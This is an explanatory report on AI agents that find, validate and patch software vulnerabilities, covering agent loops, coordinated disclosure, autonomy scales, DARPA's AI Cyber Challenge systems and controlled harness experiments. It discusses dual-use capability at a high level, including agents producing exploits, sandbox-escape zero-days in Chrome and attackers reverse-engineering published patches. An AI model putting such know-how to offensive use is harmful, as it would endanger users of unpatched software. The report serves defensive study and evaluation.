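# AI agents that find, exploit and patch software flaws

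## Agents, software flaws and the meaning of dual use

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write and repair programs. Security researchers use them to look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone break a security rule, for instance by reading another person's files or taking over a machine. Both jobs use the same abilities. An agent that can trace an error through a large program and change its approach when a test fails can find a vulnerability, then either repair it or write an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain something the software should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

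Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that calls a search engine once and one that works on a problem for days can both be called agents. For security work, the useful distinction is whether the system works in a loop. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) contrast a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response, with an agent, which acts, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action.

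### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it can use, such as a shell for running commands. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

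The model only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out actions and supplies the tools, memory, instructions and checks. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds to the text the model must read. Because a model can process only a limited amount at once, Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when it passes a set size. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* concludes that capability is a property of the model and harness together. A strong model can do badly on long tasks if the harness gives it no structured memory and no way to recover from an interruption, and a weaker model in a better harness can be more dependable. Scores reported for a model therefore nearly always measure the combination of model and harness.

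A small repair illustrates the loop. Suppose a booking program rejects every date of 29 February, and its owner tells an agent to fix the date parser, the code that turns typed dates into dates the program can use. The model plans to reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, change it and run the program's tests. It writes a new test to check that the parser accepts 29 February 2024. The test fails, which confirms the fault. The model then searches the code, finds a table of month lengths that gives February 28 days, and changes the 28 to 29.

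The new test now passes, but an older test fails because the parser accepts 29 February 2023, which is not a real date. The harness passes the failure message back to the model, which revises its plan to let the length of February vary by year instead of using a single number in the table. Its second fix applies the leap-year rule (every fourth year, except century years not divisible by 400), and all the tests pass. The owner's one-sentence instruction mentioned neither tests nor leap years. The agent reached a correct repair by splitting the job into steps and using the failure message to revise its plan.

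### Decomposition and feedback

Decomposition, or splitting a goal into smaller tasks, can happen in several places. In the date-parser case the model did it, and Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to keep such a plan up to date. This flexible planning is the norm in security research, where 80% of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed describe agents that revise their next steps based on what they have just observed.

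A harness can instead fix the stages in advance and leave the model to carry out each one. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) set out such a sequence for finding vulnerabilities. The agent first studies the target, then narrows the search to particular components and classes of flaw, proposes candidate flaws, tests each one, and passes on those that survive. In their experience as practitioners, agents do better this way than when asked to find vulnerabilities in one go, but they did not run a controlled trial.

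Several agents can also share the work. In the review by Nie and colleagues, 54% of the papers use a single agent and 46% use more than one. In the multi-agent systems, a planning agent often hands tasks to specialists, and sometimes agents of equal standing debate and vote. For the date parser, one agent might write the fix and a second might review it. A system can also combine features of both arrangements. RepoAudit, a code-auditing system in the same review, runs as a single agent but has separate components for exploring the code and checking each suspected bug.

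Feedback is any result of an action that the agent uses to choose the next one. Nie and colleagues found agents learning from tool output, failed commands, records of a program's execution, remarks by human analysts, criticism from other agents and changes in the system under test. Some of these are much more reliable than others. A failing test establishes a fact about the program, at least for the case it covers, whereas another model's opinion of a patch may be wrong. Someone looking for a way into a system gets a lot of reliable feedback, since a program either crashes or does not. Someone repairing a flaw gets less. Without that older test for 2023, nothing would have shown that the first fix was wrong.

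The loop in this form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions. It enlarged the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is language. A "thought" from *L* changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the text from which the model picks its next action. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, invented facts accounted for 56% of the sampled failures of a model that reasoned without looking anything up, and for none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the other model's. ReAct was also slightly less accurate overall on those questions.

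Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. After a failure, the model writes itself a short lesson, and the harness gives it the last few lessons before the next attempt. A ReAct agent with this memory completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed *ReAct*'s explanation of its own gains. It found that performance on the same kind of household task came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, not from alternating reasoning with action. A design can succeed for reasons its designers did not intend, and finding those reasons requires tests that change one part at a time.

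### The life of a vulnerability

The leap-day fault is a nuisance, and it would become a vulnerability only if someone could use it to get round a rule. Finding vulnerabilities has long relied on two families of automatic tools, which Bajaj and colleagues describe. Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance by tracing where data from an outsider can travel. It raises false alarms because it allows for more behaviour than the program can show. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The crashes it finds are real, but it may never reach the part of the program where a flaw lies. Agents can use both kinds of tool, and they can also read the code and guess what its author overlooked.

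Discovery produces candidate flaws, many of which are not real. Validation identifies the real ones, usually by producing a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that shows the flaw exists. An exploit can serve as this proof. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in vulnerability research, reports that until recently human experts did both the validation and the later repair.

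A well-meaning finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's owner and allows time for a fix, usually 90 days, before publishing. This is called coordinated disclosure. Lbath and colleagues note that it relies on discovery being scarce, so that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities the owner does not know of or has not yet fixed) in a year. That figure may no longer be reliable if agents make discovery easy for everyone.

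The owner's developers check the report and write a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. Patch validation checks that the patch removes the cause without breaking anything else. Passing the tests is not enough to show this. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had applied a simpler rule, that every fourth year is a leap year. The tests for 2024 and 2023 would both have passed, but the parser would still have accepted 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. Human developers also write incomplete patches. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

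After releasing the patch, the owner usually publishes the flaw, often with a CVE record, an entry in the public international list of known vulnerabilities. The zero-day is then an n-day, a publicly known flaw that has a patch but can still be exploited on every machine whose user has not installed it. Large organisations can take over half a year to install a fix for client software on 90% of their computers, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite.

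CERT/CC, a centre that helps finders and vendors deal with one another, adapts an international standard to describe much the same process in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It notes that the phases can occur out of order or recur, for example when several companies receive one report and each has to validate it independently.

### Dual use, task by task

A tool or skill is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. Calling "AI for security" as a whole dual-use is not very informative, because the stages just described differ in whom they help. Lbath and colleagues assess four tasks: discovering a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. They class patching as primarily defensive and the other three as serving both attackers and defenders.

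Discovery yields the same knowledge whether the finder is a defender who reports the flaw or an attacker who keeps it secret. Validation is, if anything, more evenly shared, since a working exploit is both the most convincing evidence a finder can show a doubtful maintainer and what an intruder needs. Even patch validation could help an attacker, because a check that shows a maintainer that a fix is incomplete would also show an attacker that the flaw remains open.

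Even patching can help attackers as well as the people who run the software, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 article on n-days that "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug". An attacker can compare the old and new versions, work back from the changes to an exploit, and target machines that have not yet installed the patch. Every security patch therefore starts a race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw, and tools that speed up the writing of patches do not by themselves speed up their installation.

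Defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard methods of quality assurance, while attackers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, face no such constraint. A hospital cannot accept a patch that works only most of the time, but an intruder can tolerate many failed attempts if one succeeds.

### Scales for autonomy and correctness

Reports about agents are hard to compare, because "an AI found this bug" can mean anything from a useful hint to a finished piece of work. Lbath and colleagues built two scales to distinguish these cases. The autonomy scale follows the structure of the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation, so each level depends on how much of the task is left to the human. They rate each of the four tasks separately. The examples in this table use the date parser.

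| Level | What the system can do | What the programmer still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | Finds and fixes the fault alone |
| A1 | Advise | Asks what might be wrong, then does every search, edit and test |
| A2 | Carry out the steps a human specifies | Orders each step, such as a test for 29 February 2024 |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task | Sets the project up for the agent, or steps in when it gets stuck |
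| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention | Points the agent at the parser and waits |
| A5 | Choose its own targets, work across many of them over long periods and recover from its own failures | Nothing, not even choosing the program |

A human who checks the result afterwards does not lower the level, since that check is how one measures correctness. The correctness scale rests on precision:

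precision = correct results delivered ÷ all results delivered

A result is a reported vulnerability, a verdict or a patch, and whoever receives it, such as the maintainer or an independent reviewer, decides whether it is correct. At C0 most results are incorrect, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1 most are correct, but each still needs checking. At C2 results are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate exists. C3 is the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A rating of A4·C2 describes a system that finishes the task alone and is right about as often as an expert.

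Lbath and colleagues chose precision because one can check every result a system delivers, while nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed. The choice is reasonable, but an agent that reports ten real flaws and overlooks a thousand still scores 100%. A high score means that maintainers will waste little time on false reports, but it does not show how much danger remains in the code.

Assigning the levels also takes judgment. The survey used AI agents to gather and score the published evidence, and two of its authors then checked the scores. When they first rated the 16 most recent entries on their own, they matched the automatic rating of autonomy on only 10. They spelled out their rules, had everything rescored, and then agreed on 107 of the 119 ratings they kept. A difference of one level between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is more autonomous than the other.

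The scale from Lbath and colleagues also rates what a system has shown it can do on real software, which is narrower than "autonomy" may suggest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and treats the level as a design decision. Under that definition, a very capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy. A company could sell a model that has reached A4 in a product that stops for approval at every step, and an attacker with the same model could run it without those approvals.

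### Kinds of evidence

Lbath and colleagues also grade the source of each claim: E1 for a developer's own report, E2 for a report with details that outsiders can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 for a result that an independent party has confirmed. Evidence also differs in the question it can answer. Competitions show whether a complete system can find and repair flaws within a time limit, often flaws that the organisers planted. Controlled comparisons change one part of a system, such as its memory or its reviewer, and measure what that part contributes.

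Benchmarks give different models the same prepared tasks, so they are useful for ranking models but not for comparing attack with defence. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which paired attack and repair tasks on the same flaws, warns that the gap between the scores does not measure an advantage, because the two kinds of task have different criteria for success. In some of its contests, the attacker also won whenever the defender's repair failed to build or broke the program, so the attacker's win count partly reflects poor repairs rather than skill at attack.

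Tests on real software show whether agents can find previously unknown flaws, and maintainers' accounts show how useful the resulting reports are to them. Public records can show whether disclosures, fixes and attacks have changed in number or speed worldwide, but they seldom identify the tool used to find a flaw. Incident reports document that attackers have used agents, but they are a weak guide to how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. Theoretical models contain no observations of their own, but they can show which quantities, such as how quickly patches are installed relative to how quickly flaws are exploited, would decide the balance between attackers and defenders if the models' assumptions held.

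## How competition systems divide the work of finding and patching flaws

Automated systems were competing to find and patch flaws years before language models could help them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. In the qualifying round, the entrants together found flaws in 99 of 131 programs. Seven systems then competed without human help in an eleven-hour final in Las Vegas. Each defended its own copies of programs it had never seen and attacked its rivals' copies, while a referee system tested the exploits and patches.

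Systems earned points for proving flaws in rivals' programs and for keeping their own secure, working and fast, so a patch that broke or slowed a program lost points. Rivals could also study a patch and learn from it. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. The system with the highest attack score combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen path. The programs were written only for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system, so success there was little evidence that a system would work on software people use.

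### Real programs with planted flaws

DARPA returned to the idea in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge. This time the targets were real open-source programs, the systems could call on language models, and they did not attack one another. The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by organisers and finalists that draws on the systems' code and the competition's logs. Many of its authors belong to Team Atlanta, which won the competition.

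Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in the summer of 2025. The final ran for about 143 hours and covered 53 challenge projects, each a version of a real program such as the network analyser Wireshark. Entrants could score points on 48 of them, which held 63 planted flaws, 40 in programs written in C and 23 in Java. The organisers based most of the flaws on past n-days but made them by hand so that a model could not recall the answer from its training text.

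In 16 of the scored projects the system had to search the whole program for flaws, and in the other 32 it had to check a set of recent changes. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), Team Atlanta's report on its own system, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole program and 6 for a set of changes. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

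The organisers set the points by how much of a developer's time a submission would save. A proof of vulnerability earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6. A correct verdict on an alarm from a static-analysis tool, which might be false, earned up to 1. Systems could also group a proof, a patch and an alarm that concerned the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the grouping was right and lost up to 7 if it was wrong. Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. For each project,

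score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + verdicts + groupings)

The multiplier depended on the share of submissions that were correct. The penalty was negligible at 90%, 6% of the score at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share correct. Theori, the company that came third, would have come second without its 16-point accuracy penalty.

In the semifinal, a system had to supply its own proof of a flaw before it could score for a patch, which held back systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. The final dropped this requirement, and the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. This was fairer but also stricter, because a patch that stops one crashing input can leave another way to reach the same flaw.

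### The results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37%. One sentence in the announcement gives the patched share as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the systems found. The best single system, ATLANTIS, found 43 flaws, according to Kim and colleagues.

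Every team's system also found at least one real flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten open-source projects, with 12 of the flaws patched.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per competition task. DARPA compares that sum with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws, but does not define "task" in its announcement. The spending figures in Kim and colleagues' report total about $355,000 for the seven teams, or more than $900 per team for each challenge project. The $152 must therefore cover something smaller than searching and repairing a whole program.

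Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on each of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and for 15 of those they had a set of recent changes to direct the search. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the gain, because nearly every team had added them to its fuzzers and few had added much else. The models helped most where an input had to follow a strict file format or pass checks that random changes almost never satisfy. This is a reasonable inference from seven very different systems, but it was not tested in a controlled experiment.

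### How ATLANTIS splits the job

ATLANTIS divides most of the work in its harness, before any model receives the code. When a project arrives, a web server starts a separate manager for it, so that a failure on one project does not stop work on the others. The manager compiles the program and finds its fuzzing drivers, the small programs that feed generated inputs to one part of the code. It then divides the project's share of the money. The team reserved $500 of its language-model budget for judging alarms. A quarter of the rest goes to patching, and two bug-finding modules split the remainder equally.

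ATLANTIS pairs a module specific to each language, ATLANTIS-C or ATLANTIS-Java, with ATLANTIS-Multilang, which works on both. ATLANTIS-C runs several fuzzers in parallel because each does well on different programs. Language models write scripts that generate promising inputs for them, and another component merges the inputs from all sources, removes duplicates and returns the useful ones to the fuzzers. ATLANTIS-Java starts at calls to security-sensitive functions and looks for ways an outsider's input could reach them. ATLANTIS-Multilang also runs fuzzers, and its agents map which functions call which, mark likely flaws and write inputs to test them. It produced about 71% of the verified proofs in the logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, though some of the logs were incomplete.

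Fuzzers and models exchange feedback. Fuzzers report which parts of the code their inputs have reached, and the models use this to target the rest. The models' inputs go to the fuzzers even when they fail to trigger a flaw, since an input that comes close may need only a small change. The verdict on an alarm also goes to the bug-finding modules, which can then concentrate on the flagged code.

A suspected proof returns to the manager, which runs it in a copy of the organisers' environment to confirm the crash. If the task concerns a set of changes, the manager also runs it on the old version, because a crash there means the changes did not introduce the flaw. It then checks for duplicates by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions running at each crash, with extra rules for particular types of bug. Only a proof that looks new goes to the patching module.

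This filter matters because fuzzers can reach the same flaw in many ways. The logs record 1,003 proofs from ATLANTIS, of which 118 passed the organisers' verification and 151 were duplicates. Lacrosse, which came last, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. But a filter that is too coarse can treat distinct flaws as duplicates. Several systems did this in a function with five planted flaws that differed only by line number. However, three systems patched flaws in that function that they had never proved, because a model detected the repeated mistake and corrected it everywhere.

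For patching, ATLANTIS has eight agents of differing design. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps and others decide for themselves what code to read next, and two are ready-made coding agents from outside the team. The module stops as soon as any agent produces a patch that passes its checks. Zhang and colleagues describe those checks:

1. The patched program must compile.
2. The proof that exposed the flaw must no longer work.
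3. The program's own tests must still pass.
4. In some of the agents, a language model judges whether the patch deals with the root cause.
5. Before submission, the system runs the patch against other known proofs as well.

If a patch fails verification, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Once a patch passes, the manager repeats the verification in its copy of the organisers' environment and submits the patch grouped with the proof of the flaw it fixes. When a new proof arrives, the system first checks whether an existing patch already stops it, because a second patch for the same flaw would lose points.

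The rules let teams submit a patch without first proving that the flaw could be triggered. Three teams, including Theori, let their systems patch suspected flaws they could not trigger, usually after a delay. Team Atlanta waited for proof, giving up some possible points for greater accuracy, and 41 of the 47 patches in its logs passed.

### Buttercup's fixed workflow

Trail of Bits's system, Buttercup, instead follows workflows that the team's engineers laid out in advance and calls a language model only where conventional tools fall short. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed that a well-divided problem does not need the strongest models. The table draws on accounts by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

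| | ATLANTIS | Buttercup |
|---|---|---|
| Design principle | Run many methods and keep whatever adds something | Divide the problem by expert rules and use models sparingly |
| Finding flaws | Models mark suspicious code, then try to trigger it | No separate marking stage; one agent judges as it goes |
| Feedback between fuzzers and models | Both directions | From models to fuzzers only |
| Patching | Eight alternative agents | Four agents in sequence, for cause, strategy, patch and review of failures |
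| Proofs used while writing a patch | One, with more before submission | Several throughout |
| Patches judged correct | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| Spending | $103,300 | $39,600 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 |

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits but spent more on each one, about $263 compared with about $181. The models in Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, took in three times as much text as those in Team Atlanta's ATLANTIS, but they were cheap enough to keep costs low.

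Buttercup largely stopped scoring partway through the final, so the scores do not show that running many methods beats a fixed workflow. The most likely cause of the stoppage is a Wireshark project whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may also have stopped Theori's system. ATLANTIS kept running and earned much of its lead in the later phases. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned almost as many points for proofs as Team Atlanta but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap between the teams. They estimate that a reliable system using only standard methods would have finished in the top three.

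The final offers good evidence that a harness must keep working when it meets awkward programs or full disks. It offers much less evidence about which way of dividing the work is best, which controlled comparisons would be better placed to show. Patch accuracy is a little more informative. The two designs differ greatly, but their accuracy was close, and both systems tested patches against more than one proof. Theori's system, RoboDuck, gave its agents more freedom than any other finalist's, and only 31.7% of its patches were correct. But that figure reflects bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects, probably caused by the team's submission strategy rather than the agents' freedom.

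### The same results for $600?

In June 2026 the security start-up RunSybil published a post called *Reproducing top results from the AIxCC with general access AI models and $600*, which Lbath and colleagues cite in their survey. AIxCC is the competition's short name, and "general access" models are those open to the public, unlike the restricted models that some laboratories offer only to selected partners. In the final a year earlier, Team Atlanta spent about 170 times the $600 in the title, and Trail of Bits spent about 65 times as much.

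That would be a very large fall if the $600 bought the same work, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. The finalists had one attempt at each project and didn't know where the flaws were, so they bought a lot of computing to reduce the risk of missing them. Anyone repeating the challenges afterwards has the benefit of hindsight. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* makes the challenges and the competition's infrastructure public, and the finalists have been releasing their systems there. A newer model may also have been trained on some of this material. RunSybil also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells agents that hack companies' software to find weaknesses, and it had raised $40 million three months earlier, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*.

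Patching a flaw was already cheap in 2025 once there was proof of it. In their laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues gave a simple patching agent, one of the eight in ATLANTIS, a ready-made proof for each of the 63 planted flaws. The agent ran on a model that the finalists could have used. Three rounds of attempts cost $222 in model fees and produced correct patches for 31 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33 for $120. These sums exclude the cost of finding the flaws and the week that one person spent checking each agent's patches. They suggest that much of the finalists' spending went on searching for flaws, running many projects at once and keeping spare capacity.

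The cost of getting competition-level results probably fell steeply between the summers of 2025 and 2026, but the factor of 170 is too uncertain to rely on. Some of the difference comes from better and cheaper models and some from hindsight, in unknown proportions. If $600 is even roughly right, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to such a search for a small software project or an intruder.

### What a competition can measure

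A competition gives every system the same programs, deadlines and budget. The organisers also knew where the planted flaws were, so they could count the nine that every system missed, a count that is impossible for ordinary software. Engineers can learn from these misses. Some of the nine sat behind several layers of encoding or encryption, where a model's small errors add up. Others made a program run too long without crashing, which gave the systems very little feedback.

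An answer key requires someone to create the flaws, and some of the planted ones were artificial back doors, marked with a label and fixable by deleting a few lines. Stenberg (2025), in *AIxCC curl details*, described the ones planted in curl, the data-transfer program he maintains, as "rather straight forward". He suspected that many current tools could find them and that the hard part was picking them out from the other problems, real or not, that such tools report. He may have underestimated the difficulty of finding them, since two of the six flaws planted in curl were not found by any finalist. Still, Lbath and colleagues class results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence and do not use them to set a system's level on their main scale.

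The organisers also did some of the preparation that real work requires by supplying programs that already compiled and had fuzzing drivers. They did not score the five projects that lacked drivers. Because the AI Cyber Challenge left out the attacks that were part of its 2016 predecessor, its scores cannot show whether the same systems would help an intruder more than a defender.

Systems also did not have to satisfy a maintainer. The organisers judged patches by running tests and then by manual assessment, because passing the tests is not enough. A maintainer also has to find time to read the report, understand the change and support it for years. After the final, DARPA partly tested whether systems could satisfy maintainers. It offered $1.4 million in prizes to finalists who used their systems on important open-source software, and tracked how the teams dealt with each project's maintainers.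 Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

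## Controlled comparisons: what decomposition and feedback add

The finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge differed in models, spending and reliability. A controlled comparison removes most of those differences. Researchers keep the task and model the same, change the harness or remove one part of it, and compare the results.

Chance can spoil such a comparison, because the same agent gives different results from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compared three coding harnesses, reports that one of its repeat runs, read alone, would have looked like a harness effect. Tuning can also spoil it, because someone who tries many harnesses on the same tasks will end up with one that suits those tasks partly by luck. *MetaVul* (2026), which describes an automatic search for harnesses that detect vulnerabilities, therefore tests the winners with other models and on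 data not used in the search.

### Instructions, maps of the code and who gains from them

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched for flaws in a real program that passes requests to language models. The program's source code was public, but no one had published the flaws, so a model could not find them by recalling existing reports. Pattern matching picked out about 150 files, an agent read them and reported flaws, and the same model rechecked its own reports in a fresh session. Galea Curmi and Wilde then had a model from a different family review the new findings that survived, and used an isolated test to try to confirm them.

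Galea Curmi and Wilde changed only what the agent received before it began reading. The most basic version was a short prompt, and another had much longer security instructions. Six more versions added information about the program to the long instructions, such as its documentation or a call graph (a map of which functions call which). The main version of the call graph came from CodeQL, a tool that lets people query source code like a database.

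They ran every version twice with four models: GPT-5.5, the most capable; Composer-2.5, strong but cheap; and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the mid-range GLM-5.1 and the small Gemma-4-31B. The table gives the average number of distinct security flaws confirmed per run. The false-report rate, in brackets, is the share of reports that passed the model's own recheck but that the later review rejected or could not confirm.

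| Model | Short prompt | Long instructions | Long instructions and CodeQL map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's main result compares the short prompt with the CodeQL version. With flaws weighted by severity, the gain was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5, so weaker models gained more. But they acknowledge that this comparison changes both the instructions and the map. The long instructions alone helped all four models. Adding the map helped Gemma further, but the other three found fewer flaws with it.

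Weaker models also tended to gain more from the instructions alone, though the gains didn't strictly follow model strength. GLM's count more than doubled, while Gemma's rose by 62%, Composer's by 26% and GPT-5.5's by 8%.

The map may not have caused the drop in GLM's and Composer's results. GLM's runs with the instructions alone cost about $71 each, while its runs with added information cost between $13 and $24. Composer's costs show a similar gap. If both models did more work in the expensive runs, that could explain much of the drop. Costs barely changed for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and with the map, one model's results fell slightly and the other's rose slightly. Neither change means much, because each version was run only twice and counts can shift by a third between runs. In a separate test on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs, each model found one or two more with the map.

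The agents in the main experiment read code without running it, so the experiment measures the benefit of knowing where to look but not the effect of feedback from tests. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark in which models look for flaws by predicting inputs, compares performance with and without feedback. Qwen3.8-Max passed 55% of its trials with feedback and 50% without, a modest gain for one model on one kind of task.

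A model's recheck of its own work is a weaker kind of feedback, and Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how often it is wrong. In a wider comparison of 24 pairings of a model with an agent program, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports on rechecking. Later review judged 680 of the rejected reports to be correct. Some duplicated reports the model had kept, but even with duplicates removed, the recheck discarded 455 real findings and kept 3,979. It left people fewer reports to read but lost about one real finding in ten.

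### Automatic improvement of harnesses and instructions

People write most harnesses by hand. In *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could design better ones. Their system, AgentFlow, represents a harness as a graph of agents, tools, messages and coordination rules. When an attempt fails, AgentFlow uses signals from the running target program to identify which part of the harness was responsible, then rewrites it. The researchers contrast this with earlier systems that learned only whether an attempt had passed or failed.

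With Claude Opus 4.6, AgentFlow scored 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, a test of general command-line work. Wizwand's leaderboard for that test, *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, lists the same model at 81.4% in the next-best harness and 65.6% in another, Terminus 2. The choice of harness can therefore matter a good deal, although AgentFlow leads the next-best one by only 2.9 percentage points.

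AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in Google Chrome using another model, Kimi K2.5. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. This is strong evidence that the model and harness together can find flaws in heavily tested software. The count alone does not show how much the harness contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same code in a plain harness.

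In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could use its own results to improve the written instructions it consults, without help from a stronger model. They changed only these instructions and kept the model and harness fixed. The agent had 30 minutes per task to produce a proof of vulnerability for a known flaw in real software. After each batch of 16 training tasks, the same model studied the attempts and revised the instructions.

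On 80 new tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, higher than the 49% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored with the original instructions. GPT-5.4 rose to 67.5% after the same process. Repeating an evaluation changed scores by only two or three points. Each model also improved when it used the instructions the other had developed, with GPT-5.4-mini reaching 65% and GPT-5.4 reaching 62%.

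Ullah and colleagues also compared ways of using the same feedback. When GPT-5.4-mini read a whole batch of results and revised the instructions in one go, it scored 41%, barely above where it started. When it first identified which check each attempt had failed, what the agent had done wrong and how the instructions had contributed, it scored 48%. Filtering the resulting advice and stopping at the right time raised the score to 55%. During training, the model could also consult the official fixes and descriptions of the flaws. Without them, it learned only whether each attempt had passed or failed, and its score rose from 36% to just 45%.

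### How a reviewer changes a patch

Reliable feedback is scarcer in repair than in attack. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system built to deal with this. The system starts from the program's code and a written report of a suspected flaw, and tests the report's claims before relying on them.

A coordinating agent first forms hypotheses about where outside input enters the program and which sensitive operation it reaches. It then assigns three agents, none of which can see the others' findings:

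- The first traces whether an outsider's input can really reach that operation.
- The second builds a proof of vulnerability and defines what would count as safe behaviour after the repair.
- The third works out which inputs the patch must block and which legitimate uses it must preserve.

A reviewing agent checks that all the findings concern the same flaw, partly by rerunning the proof. It must not treat agreement among agents as evidence or confirm a claim that only the original report supports. If a check fails, the reviewer identifies the conflict and the missing evidence, and the coordinator sends only the responsible agents back to work. Findings that pass go into a description of the flaw, which the repair agents take as given.

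Another coordinator turns this description into a list of test cases with expected results. A patching agent writes a fix and runs every case. A separate patch reviewer then examines the description, the test results and the changed code, without seeing the patching agent's reasoning. If the reviewer objects, the patching agent receives the cases that failed and the conditions the patch violated.

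For the date parser, the list might include 29 February 1900, which the incomplete leap-year patch wrongly accepted. The reviewer would send that case back to the agent, and the next patch would need to include the exception for century years. A general remark that the patch looked wrong would give the agent much less information.

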